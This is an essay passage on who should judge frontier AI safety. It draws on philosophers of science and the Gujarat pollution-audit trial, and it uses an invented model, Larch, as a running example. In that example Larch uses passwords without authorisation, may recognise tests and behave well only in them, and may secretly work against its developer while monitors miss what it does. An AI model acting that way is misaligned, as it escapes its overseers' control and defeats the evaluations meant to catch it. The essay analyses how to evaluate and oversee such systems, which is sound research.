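One can also object that if no field can justify itself by its own rules, neither can its neighbouring fields or the government. Weinberg stops at the values of society and concedes that he doesn't know who is to define them. This doesn't seem to defeat his argument, because taxpayers don't need an ultimate standard of value to notice that a physicist's love of physics is a poor reason for them to pay for it. A more practical worry is that outside judges make mistakes too. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one.

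Weinberg's remedy was mild. He wanted every panel to include people from neighbouring fields, and non-scientists as well when a panel has to decide whether research is the best way to reach a social goal. He left the judgement of competence to the experts. He didn't object to good, cheap science that fails every external test. He thought external criteria matter when scientists make large demands on everyone else. Frontier developers mostly spend investors' money, so his point about public budgets doesn't apply to them directly. But Larch's developer wants to expose hospital patients to a risk, and those patients have at least as good a reason to ask why as taxpayers do.

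This is also harder to apply to AI because Weinberg distinguishes members of a field from outsiders, while the dispute about outside evaluators is usually about who works for the company. METR's staff don't work for Anthropic, but they are AI researchers who share much of the training and many of the concerns of the people they assess. That helps them run and interpret tests, but it gives them no more right than the developer's own engineers have to accept a risk on the patients' behalf.

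### Objectivity as something a community achieves

Weinberg worried about experts who think alike. Other writers have asked how a group of experts can be objective when its members have ambitions and favourite theories. *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces part of the answer to the Vienna Circle, a group of early twentieth-century philosophers who valued science for its public forms of verification.

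Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that scientific objectivity comes from the public character of scientific method, which lets other people repeat experiments and attack arguments. It doesn't come from the impartiality of individual scientists, who are often passionately attached to their own ideas. He imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island, writes many papers and happens to reach the same results as scientists elsewhere. Popper denied that Crusoe would be doing science in the full sense, because nobody else can check his results or correct the prejudices that come from his peculiar history, and he never has to explain his work to someone who hasn't done it. A developer with thousands of employees is in a better position than Crusoe, but how much better depends on how different those employees are from each other and whether they feel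 free to disagree.

The sociologist Robert Merton described the norms of science in a 1942 essay. One of them is disinterestedness. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because rivals can check a scientist's results, so scientists usually have an interest in being honest. He saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest people, though the norm is often misread as a claim that they are. Another norm, organised scepticism, requires scientists to suspend judgement until they have examined a belief by logic and evidence. Both norms rely on scientists disclosing their findings, and Merton considered secrecy the opposite of what science requires.

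The usual reason for expecting scientists to be honest about their evidence is much weaker at a company if competitors and critics can't see that evidence. Company scientists can still be honest, as Anthropic's disclosure of the missing filters on its contractor platforms shows. But their honesty then has to depend on something else, such as their character or the fear of being found out later, and a reader can't know how far it extends.

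The philosopher Helen Longino gives the most detailed account of what such a community needs. She argues that data alone never determine which hypothesis they support. Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* gives the example of a correlation between a hormone and some behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate such behaviour and aren't just by-products of it. Similarly, Larch's 3 unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks are evidence about real use only if Larch behaves at work roughly as it does in tests. Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated because they find them obvious, so someone who doesn't share them has to point them out.

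Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) sets four conditions that a community must meet before its agreement counts as knowledge. A developer whose evidence is confidential meets some of these conditions better than others.

The community needs publicly recognised forums where people can criticise evidence, methods and reasoning. Even if a developer's internal reviews are excellent, a university researcher who doubts that Larch's monitoring software catches 98% of unauthorised actions can do little to challenge that figure unless the developer publishes how it arrived at it.

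The community must also change its beliefs in response to criticism, not just tolerate dissent. Anthropic's record here is mixed. It raised its misalignment rating after an internal argument but left Mythos 5's criticisms largely unanswered. Outsiders know about both cases, but they can't know about objections that a company ignored and never mentioned.

Longino also requires public standards that anyone may use to evaluate the community's work. Published safety frameworks count in the developers' favour here. She wants standards to evolve, but expects people to criticise them by appealing to other standards and goals that they hold fixed for the moment. When a company rewords a threshold, readers can't tell whether the change is an improvement or an excuse unless the company shows the reasoning and test results behind it.

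*What counts as relevant criticism?* (2024) identifies a tension in Longino's account and tries to resolve it. A community's goals should be open to criticism, but no one is obliged to respond to criticism that doesn't fit those goals. A developer whose stated goal is to be safer than its competitors could therefore treat "nobody should be building this" as irrelevant. Longino's rule, read strictly, would allow this, which looks like a reason not to let the developer set the goals alone.

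The last condition is equality of intellectual authority, which Longino later renamed "tempered" equality. Agreement has to come from a discussion that includes every relevant perspective, not from political or economic power. She doesn't mean that everyone's opinion on every subject is worth the same whatever their training. This is probably the hardest condition for a developer to meet, because an employee whose objection would delay a release works for the people who want the release. Confidentiality has little to do with this difficulty.

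A company could meet all four conditions among its own staff and still have a problem because, as Longino points out, assumptions shared by every member of a community escape criticism. She adds that good internal debate can make these assumptions seem stronger, because they keep surviving it. She therefore distinguishes narrow justification, in which a claim survives criticism from everyone inside the community, from broad justification, in which it also survives criticism from outside. A developer acting alone can reach only the narrow kind. Embedded evaluators who can see the evidence but publish only their conclusions get it part of the way to the broad kind. A few outsiders can then criticise the evidence, but everyone else has to trust them.

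Longino's conditions concern whether other people have good grounds to believe a secretive laboratory's claims about its models, not whether those claims are true.

### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo offers a standard of evidence that applies to both insiders and outsiders. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed that test had it been false. She calls such a test severe. A test that the claim would have passed either way provides no evidence for it, even if the claim is true.

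Say that Larch's developer retrains the model and claims that it now does something unauthorised in fewer than one task in 1,000. The testers run 1,000 tasks and see no violations. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the claim would be false, and the chance of a clean result would be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A false claim would pass the test more than a third of the time. With 3,000 tasks, the chance drops to about 5%, and the test starts to look severe. But if Larch recognises nine out of ten test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only about 300 of the 3,000 tasks could reveal a failure. The chance of a clean result then rises back to 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, though the testers see the same 3,000 clean tasks in both cases.

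Selective reporting, which Mayo stresses, has a similar effect. If the developer runs the 1,000-task test three times and reports only the best run, a model with a true rate of one in 1,000 has a 75% chance of producing at least one clean run. So to work out how severe a test was, readers need to know what else the developer tried, which tests it dropped and when it decided to stop, as well as the published result.

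A calculation like this isn't possible for some of the evidence that developers rely on. For example, nobody knows how likely Anthropic's survey of 16 employees would have been to reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher if that had been true.

Insiders have an advantage in meeting Mayo's standard, because the people who know a system best are often best placed to think of a test that it would fail if something were wrong. They may also be reluctant to run that test. Severity comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide whether a 5% chance of passing a dangerous model is low enough. The answer depends on how much harm the mistake would do. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk.

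### When nobody agrees what a correct test is

To judge how severe a test is, one has to know what result it would give if the claim were false, and sometimes nobody knows. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Weber may have been wrong, or their detectors may have been bad. To find out whether a detector was good, they had to know whether there were waves for it to detect, but finding that out required a good detector. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied the case, called this circle the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985).

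This problem doesn't arise everywhere. Collins also followed scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser, and they easily agreed on whether one worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Similarly, evaluators can see from a log that Larch used a password without permission, without needing a theory of machine motives. The problem does arise with claims such as "Larch is not secretly working against its developer". If an evaluator looks for hidden intentions and finds none, either they don't exist or the test can't detect them. If a second evaluator does find some, the developer can say that the test provoked behaviour that would never occur in real use.

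Outside evaluators do not avoid this problem just by being outsiders. When they disagree with the developer about misalignment, each side can take the other's result as proof that its test was bad, and hiring a third evaluator may only add a third kind of test.

Physicists eventually stopped believing Weber. Collins thinks the experiments alone didn't compel them to. The philosopher Allan Franklin disagrees and points out that Weber's critics had good reasons, including errors in his analysis. The critics had also calibrated their instruments by feeding in artificial pulses of known energy, and their methods detected these better than Weber's did. Collins replies that calibration assumes the artificial pulse resembles a real signal.

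AI evaluators can calibrate too. They can train several copies of a model, plant a hidden flaw in some of them, and see whether a test finds it. If the developer's test finds 3 planted flaws out of 10 and the outsider's finds 9, that is a good reason to prefer the outsider's, and the two sides could agree on this before they see either test's results on the real model. Collins's worry still applies, since a planted flaw may be much easier to find than one that developed during months of training. But the two sides now have a more definite question to settle, which is how closely the planted flaws resemble natural ones.

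### What a layperson can go on

The hospital director can't calibrate anything, but he may have to choose between a developer's scientist who says Larch is safe and an outside evaluator who says it isn't. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that people in this position might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

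Arguments are less useful than they sound, because much of what experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. The director can still watch how the argument goes. If the evaluator answers every point the developer makes, and the developer can't answer the evaluator's points, the director has some reason to think that the evaluator knows more. But Goldman warns that a quick and polished speaker can look better informed than she is. Confidentiality also weakens this evidence. If the developer's scientist says she has data that answer an objection but can't show them, the director can't tell whether she has won the point.

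A novice can find out about experts' interests more easily. If only one of two experts has a reason to slant their testimony, Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other. He cites a study in which cancer drug research funded by drug companies was much less likely to reach unfavourable conclusions than research funded by non-profit organisations. In the Larch case, the developer plainly has an interest. The evaluator may have one too, if it depends on the developer for its next contract or if alarming findings bring it donations.

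Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether there is one. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else understands how she does it.

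Checking predictions against outcomes works slowly for rare disasters. Larch's developer expects 0.11 hospital outages a year, and a critic thinks the rate is five times higher. The chance of three years without an outage is 72% if the developer is right and 19% if the critic is right. Three years without an outage would therefore favour the developer by a factor of less than four, and by then the company would have replaced Larch several times. Predictions about common events are much more useful. The developer could say in advance how many unauthorised actions Larch will attempt next month and what share the monitoring software will catch. Anyone with access to the counts could compare the prediction with the result within weeks.

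### Why separate employment is not enough

A developer invokes the remaining item on Goldman's list, agreement among experts, when it announces that outsiders have confirmed its findings. Goldman shows that such agreement can be worthless as evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing the same opinion from a hundred followers gives you no more reason to accept it than hearing it from the guru. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. Even if she isn't a blind follower, her agreement adds nothing if she is 80% likely to agree with him whether he is right or wrong.

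Most real reviewers are somewhere between followers and strangers. Let two of them review a model that has a serious flaw, and let each miss it 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

If their errors are correlated, the chance is higher. Write *p* for the chance that each misses the flaw and *r* for the correlation between their misses. Then the chance that both miss it is

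*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *r* = 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss the flaw is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, or 19.5%, more than twice the 9% for independent reviewers. If the first reviewer misses the flaw, the second will miss it 65% of the time, even though each has an overall miss rate of 30%.

The table adds a weaker reviewer who makes unrelated mistakes. Its last column assumes that one model in five has a serious flaw and that reviewers always approve sound models.

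| Second reviewer | Misses the flaw when working alone | Both reviewers miss it | Chance that an approved model is flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | n/a | 30% (first reviewer only) | 7.0% |
| Equally good, errors correlated at 0.5 | 30% | 19.5% | 4.6% |
| Weaker, errors independent | 50% | 15% | 3.6% |
| Equally good, errors independent | 30% | 9% | 2.2% |

An outsider who misses half of all flaws is a better second reviewer than a reviewer who misses only 30% but tends to miss the same ones as the developer. In this example, the weaker outsider remains the better choice until she misses 65%. Outsiders can therefore know much less about the system than insiders and still be worth having, provided they miss different flaws, which answers part of the case for insiders. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real figure for any pair of AI reviewers could be higher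 or lower.

The formula has no term for who pays the reviewers. A shared employer can make their errors correlate, because both reviewers then have the same reason to hope for good news, but correlated errors also have other causes that separate employers would not remove.

Reviewers who use the same data inherit the same flaws. An outsider who assesses Larch from the developer's logs will overlook the department that switched off its monitoring software, just as the developer did, because the logs don't include that department's actions. Similarly, if both reviewers use the same AI model to search thousands of transcripts for bad behaviour, they will both miss what it fails to flag.

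Shared training is harder to avoid. Few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them learned from the same papers and from each other. Goldman notes that experts in a single field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from some third expert, even when they have never influenced one another. Shared training also brings shared assumptions, which are Longino's concern. If everyone in the field assumes that a scheming model would reveal itself somewhere in its written reasoning, ten separate organisations can read that reasoning, find nothing, and all be wrong for the same reason. Rolin (2021) quotes Longino's view that effective criticism requires a diversity of perspectives. The formula gives one reason for this, since people with different perspectives are more likely to make different mistakes.

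Variety among the reviewers has its limits too, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all serious flaws are easy to find and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 55%. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. Two reviewers who share no data, tools, training or assumptions will both miss 0.25% of the easy flaws and about 30% of the hard ones, or roughly 15% overall. Reducing that to 9% or lower takes better methods for finding the hard flaws, or more reviewers who know where to look for them.

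## Can scientists alone decide how much risk is acceptable?

In the example at the end of the last section, two equally good and fully independent reviewers check each model, and 2.2% of the models they both approve still have a serious flaw. Better testing could lower that figure, but somebody has to decide when it is low enough to release a model.

### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs to be much surer than someone checking a batch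 of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Other writers had already pointed out that people's values influence which problems they choose to study. Rudner thought this a weak argument, because an opponent can reply that this choice comes before the science begins. Accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, however, is part of the science itself. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the harm that follows.

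The testers of Larch, the invented model, face the same choice when they decide what counts as a pass. In this example, a version is good if it does something unauthorised once in 10,000 tasks, and bad if it does so once in 1,000. The testers run 3,000 tasks on each version.

| Rule for passing | Bad versions that pass | Good versions that fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No unauthorised actions | 5% | 26% |
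| At most one unauthorised action | 20% | 4% |

A statistician can calculate every number in the table, but which rule is better depends on how much worse it is to use a bad version than to scrap a good one. A longer test would improve both columns, but the testers would have to decide how much time and money that improvement is worth.

### Can scientists just report the probability?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. He proposed that they instead report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it.

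His example is the hypothesis that a batch of vaccine is free from active polio virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but too weak for the children, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will mislead one of them. Always applying the strictest standard would deny the monkeys a vaccine that was good enough for them. If the scientist instead tells the doctor and the vet how probable the hypothesis is, each can make the right decision.

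This division of labour is attractive for AI. Larch's developer could report a 2% chance that the model is unsafe, and the hospital director, the state and the developer's own executives could each decide what to do about it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal.

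Jeffrey seems to have the stronger argument logically. A skater can be 80% confident that the ice will hold without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. But a scientist who advises other people has to put her confidence into words or numbers, and later philosophers have tried to use this fact to rescue Rudner's conclusion. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, then rebuilds it for scientists who advise policy makers by considering the form in which they must communicate their results and the difference between private and public decisions.

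An expert whose opinion falls between two labels has to choose one, and she may reasonably ask which mistake would do more harm. Anthropic had this problem when it wavered between calling its misalignment risk "very low" and "low". A numerical range would reduce the problem, but somebody would still have to decide how wide the range should be.

### Choices inside the measurement

The philosopher Heather Douglas makes a more damaging objection to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She points out that scientists can make mistakes with harmful consequences long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. The people who later receive a probability usually know nothing about these choices.

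Her main case is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published it in 1978, after dosing rats for two years and examining slides of their livers for tumours. Another pathologist read the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven read them again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different results. The seven pathologists used a new classification meant to be clearer, but they still couldn't agree and had to settle cases by majority vote. After their reading, the state of Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxins.

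A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, so regulators may protect the public too little. If she treats them all as cancers, industry may pay for rules nobody needed. Scientists often guard against bias by not telling the pathologist which animals received the chemical. That couldn't fully work here, because rats on the two higher doses had visible liver damage, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

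Scientists also disagreed about what the study meant. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours. That dose may have been safe, or a group of 50 rats may have been too small to reveal an increase of one percentage point, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed there wasn't, such as the United States.

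AI evaluators face borderline cases too. Suppose that besides the 3 clear violations in Larch's 1,000 tasks, the testers find 6 others in which Larch used a password from a file that a user had asked it to read. If they count only the clear cases, they expect one hospital outage every nine years, as before. If they count all 9, they expect one every three years.

Jeffrey has an answer in this case, because the testers can publish both counts and let readers choose, as good evaluators should. But a real evaluation involves hundreds of such choices, including which runs to discard as faulty and when to stop looking for better ways to provoke the model. Nobody could report them all, and only an expert could use such a list.

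Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence that it is. She also accepts that values matter little where the chance of error is tiny, or where an error would affect nobody outside the field. Physicists who study the properties of atom beams, for example, probably don't need to consider values.

Jeffrey's division of labour therefore holds only in a weaker form. A developer's scientists can estimate the risk without deciding whether to release the model, but their estimate will already reflect some of their own views about which mistakes matter. Neither Rudner nor Douglas gives a reason to think that scientists have better values than hospital patients. Outside evaluators have the same problem. One with a reputation for raising alarms may be inclined to count all 6 borderline cases, while a developer may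 be inclined to count none. Rudner advised being precise about which value judgements one is making, and both sides could do this by writing down their rules for borderline cases before the test.

### When to release

People who agree on the probability that a system is unsafe may still disagree about whether to release it. Let *p* be that probability, *L* the loss from releasing an unsafe system, and *D* the loss from withholding a safe one, such as the good it would have done.

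Releasing the system causes a loss only if it is unsafe, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Withholding it causes a loss only if it is safe, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Someone who wants the smaller expected loss should release when

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Adding *p* × *D* to both sides gives *p* × (*D* + *L*) < *D*, which means

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*).

This is the release rule, which applies the standard rule for rational choice that Jeffrey uses for bets. Only the ratio of *L* to *D* matters, so the developer and the public can each measure losses in their own units.

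All the values of *D* and *L* in the table are invented. The developer in the first row loses some revenue if it withholds a safe system and nine times as much if it releases an unsafe one. The public in the second row loses 199 times as much from an unsafe release as from an unnecessary delay, because most of the harm falls on people outside the company. The last two columns show the expected losses when *p* is 2%.

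| Who decides | *D* | *L* | Releases below | Expected loss from releasing | Expected loss from withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Public | 5 | 995 | 0.5% | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Public, if the benefits are large | 200 | 995 | 16.7% | 19.9 | 196 |

If *p* is 2%, the developer would release the system and the public in the second row would withhold it, even though both accept the same evidence and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Further tests would end the disagreement if they moved *p* below 0.5% or above 10%. Between those figures, greater scientific skill doesn't give either side a better claim to be right about whether to release.

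The public can be less cautious than the developer. If Larch could find treatments for common diseases, the public might lose a great deal from a delay, while the developer would collect only a small part of the benefit. In the third row, *D* is 200 and the public would release the system at any probability below 16.7%. If *p* were 12%, the public would want the system and the developer would hold it back. With *L* at 995, the public becomes more permissive than the developer once *D* exceeds about 111. So an outside body wouldn't always have reason to block a release, and one that is blamed only for disasters may be too strict.

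The rule leaves out other options a developer often has, such as releasing a system to a few users first or testing it for another month. "The public" also includes people who would gain from Larch and people who would only bear the risk, and adding up their losses is itself a moral choice.

The rule also needs a value for *p*. Jeffrey reported that, according to the leading school of statistics in his day, there is often no reasonable way to assign one. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed a rule called minimax, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If they applied minimax directly to the table, both the developer and the public would withhold the system however small *p* was, because *L* is larger than *D* in every row. Jeffrey called minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism, but he accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right and said nobody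 had explained when. The people who judge AI systems would therefore have to choose a decision rule as well as the losses to put into it.

### Questions that science can't answer

Alvin Weinberg took up this difficulty in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), where he used the word "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask in the language of science but that science can't answer.

Weinberg gave the example of a low dose of radiation that might raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. To check this directly, researchers would need about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%. Serious reactor accidents raise a similar problem. Engineers had calculated the chance at about one in 10 million per reactor per year by listing the ways components could fail and combining the failure rates. Checking that figure by experience would mean running 1,000 reactors for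 10,000 years. Weinberg distrusted the calculation partly because nobody could prove that the list of failures was complete.

The estimate for Larch has the same structure. Testers can measure how often Larch does something unauthorised and how often the monitoring software catches it. They can't easily check the guess that one in 10,000 of the actions the software misses causes a hospital outage. To show with 95% confidence that the true figure is no higher, they would need about 30,000 such actions without an outage. At 3 a day that would take 27 years, and the test would expose hospitals to the risk of outages. The list of ways Larch could cause harm may also be incomplete. Anthropic's own assessment once overlooked the contractor platforms where its filters weren't running.

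Testing many copies of an AI model is cheaper than testing many mice or reactors. Testers could put Larch through millions of simulated tasks, so a larger test may be enough to answer some seemingly trans-scientific questions about rare failures. But testing Larch on a million tasks that resemble one another may reveal little about how it would handle an unusual one, and Larch may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

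Catastrophes that depend on particular people are harder to predict. Weinberg doubted that social scientists would ever predict individual behaviour reliably, and gave the example of President Kennedy having to guess what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis. Similarly, running a model more often won't show whether a skilled person will try to build a biological weapon with its help next year.

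Another *Science and Trans-Science*, a letter in the journal Minerva, argued that Weinberg had confused questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. The distinction matters for AI because researchers may eventually learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings. Whether Larch is secretly working against its developer would then be an ordinary scientific question, so calling it trans-scientific now shouldn't be an excuse to stop studying it.

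Very rare AI catastrophes therefore partly fit Weinberg's category. He thought scientists should first settle everything science can settle and make clear where their knowledge ends. He admitted that experts find this hard. In a bitter dispute about low-level radiation, neither side was willing to say that the question had no scientific answer. He recommended hearings for what remained, where experts from opposing sides answer questions in front of someone with the power to decide. Larch's developer would have to admit at such a hearing that the one in 10,000 was a guess. Weinberg left conflicts over values to politics.

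He believed that public involvement had made American nuclear reactors safer, though he worried that it also spread exaggerated fears. Soviet engineers, who faced less public debate, at first built pressurised water reactors without containment shells because they thought the kind of accident that would require them was not credible. They later added the shells.

Engineers can also make an unanswerable question matter less. The dispute about radiation from American reactors eased once engineers could build reactors that emitted at most a hundredth of the original limit. Similarly, Larch's developer could cut off the model's access to outside networks for most tasks. The one-in-10,000 figure would still be a guess, but it would apply to far fewer actions.

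### Compared with what?

These calculations all measure absolute risk, treating Larch as if it were the only system of its kind. A developer with competitors may prefer to count only the risk it adds, the marginal risk that Anthropic's risk reports estimate.

Anthropic used to hold itself to an absolute standard of risk. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it committed to reducing risk "to acceptable levels" until it could put the required safeguards in place. In the July 2026 version, it no longer promises to meet such a standard regardless of what others do. It still promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it also promises to delay that model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

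The argument from added risk is easy to misuse if one ignores added benefit. The public in the second row of the table accepts release only if the probability that a system is unsafe is below 0.5%, and Larch's probability is still 2%. Suppose that if the developer withdrew Larch, 90% of its work would go to an equally useful and equally risky rival, and that harm and benefit both rise in proportion to the work. Larch's added risk is then a tenth of 2%, or 0.2%, which is below the public's threshold. But the rival would also have supplied 90% of the benefit. Releasing Larch adds an expected loss of 1.99 and an expected benefit of 0.49, so the public should still reject it.

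With these numbers, releasing Larch becomes the better choice once the rival system's probability of being unsafe exceeds about 2.2%. The decision therefore depends on a small difference in risk between Larch and a system that Larch's developer probably can't inspect. The rival company's managers may well believe that their system is the safer one, in which case both companies release.

Better information about rivals would improve the estimate of added risk, but it wouldn't show that added risk is the right thing to measure. Someone who cares only about the total number of people harmed would say added risk is the right measure. But a patient injured because of Larch could reasonably hold the company responsible for the harm its product did, even if another company would have done the same harm, and no measurement of Larch would prove her wrong.

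The choice also depends on who is judging. Anthropic may be unable to prevent the risks it describes as "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a government can restrict every developer in its territory at once and negotiate with other governments about developers elsewhere. It therefore has much less reason than a company to judge by added risk alone. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

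## What happened in other industries when firms judged themselves or paid their judges?

Letting outsiders decide helps only if they judge more accurately or more honestly than the developer. Other industries have decades of experience with in-house inspectors, outside inspectors hired by the firm, and government inspectors. The best evidence is a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The auditors were outsiders from the start, yet they reported a great deal of illegal pollution as legal.

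### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to have an outside audit every year. An audit firm visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures what comes out of its chimneys and drains, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams need qualified members and a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own audit firm.

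*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that these audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

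Together with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits, and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
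- Engineering colleges that never audited plants of this kind went back unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and re-measured a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there. If the plants had been in that band because they were complying as cheaply as possible, the colleges would have found them there too.

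The table covers all the pollutants the researchers compared. Its figures are sums of the paper's estimates, so they are approximate.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, 44.3% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors reported roughly two thirds of those as legal (28.8 ÷ 44.3 ≈ 0.65). Under the new system, they reported about one in seven over-limit readings as legal.

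The new system changed how the same auditors reported, rather than attracting more honest ones. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. A given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the new system than at a plant in the old one.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator acted mainly against extreme polluters. It threatened to close plants or had their power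 cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where plants were just over it. So better information mostly changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear the regulator. AI evaluators who can only publish their findings depend on others to act on them.

Because the researchers tested all the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed, though there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at old-system plants, apparently because they realised someone might check them there too. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still write whatever the plant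 wants.

Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which supported the trial, reports that the state began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees in January 2015. Four years later, the on-site re-checks still hadn't started, and officials were reading the audit reports themselves. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the scheme but decided to let firms keep certifying their own compliance.

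The auditors in Gujarat could visit the plants and measure what they needed to, but the old system failed because the plants chose and paid them. This suggests that having a different employer from the scientists it checks does not by itself make an AI evaluator reliable.

The Gujarat remedy would be hard to copy in AI, because it relied on measurements that everyone accepted. Auditors and re-checkers sampled the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology and standard procedures, and the law fixed the limit. When the auditors' readings were much lower than the re-checks on average, and bunched just below the limit, it was fairly clear that the auditors were wrong. Some of the checks on Larch, the invented model, are similar. A second team could recount the unauthorised actions in a random fifth of its test logs, or visit the departments that use it and see whether the monitoring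 software is switched on. But if two evaluators disagree about whether Larch is secretly working against its developer, no measurement can settle the matter, so paying for accuracy would mean paying evaluators to agree with whoever does the re-check.

There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants. If it faked all 15 reports and each had a 20% chance of a re-check, the chance of at least one re-check would be

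1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%.

For an evaluator with three AI developers as clients, the same calculation gives 49%. With so few developers, though, somebody could re-check every report, so this problem is much easier to solve than the lack of agreed measurements. Random assignment would also need changes. Duflo and colleagues suggest that each assignment should probably last more than a year where an auditor takes a long time to learn a client's business.

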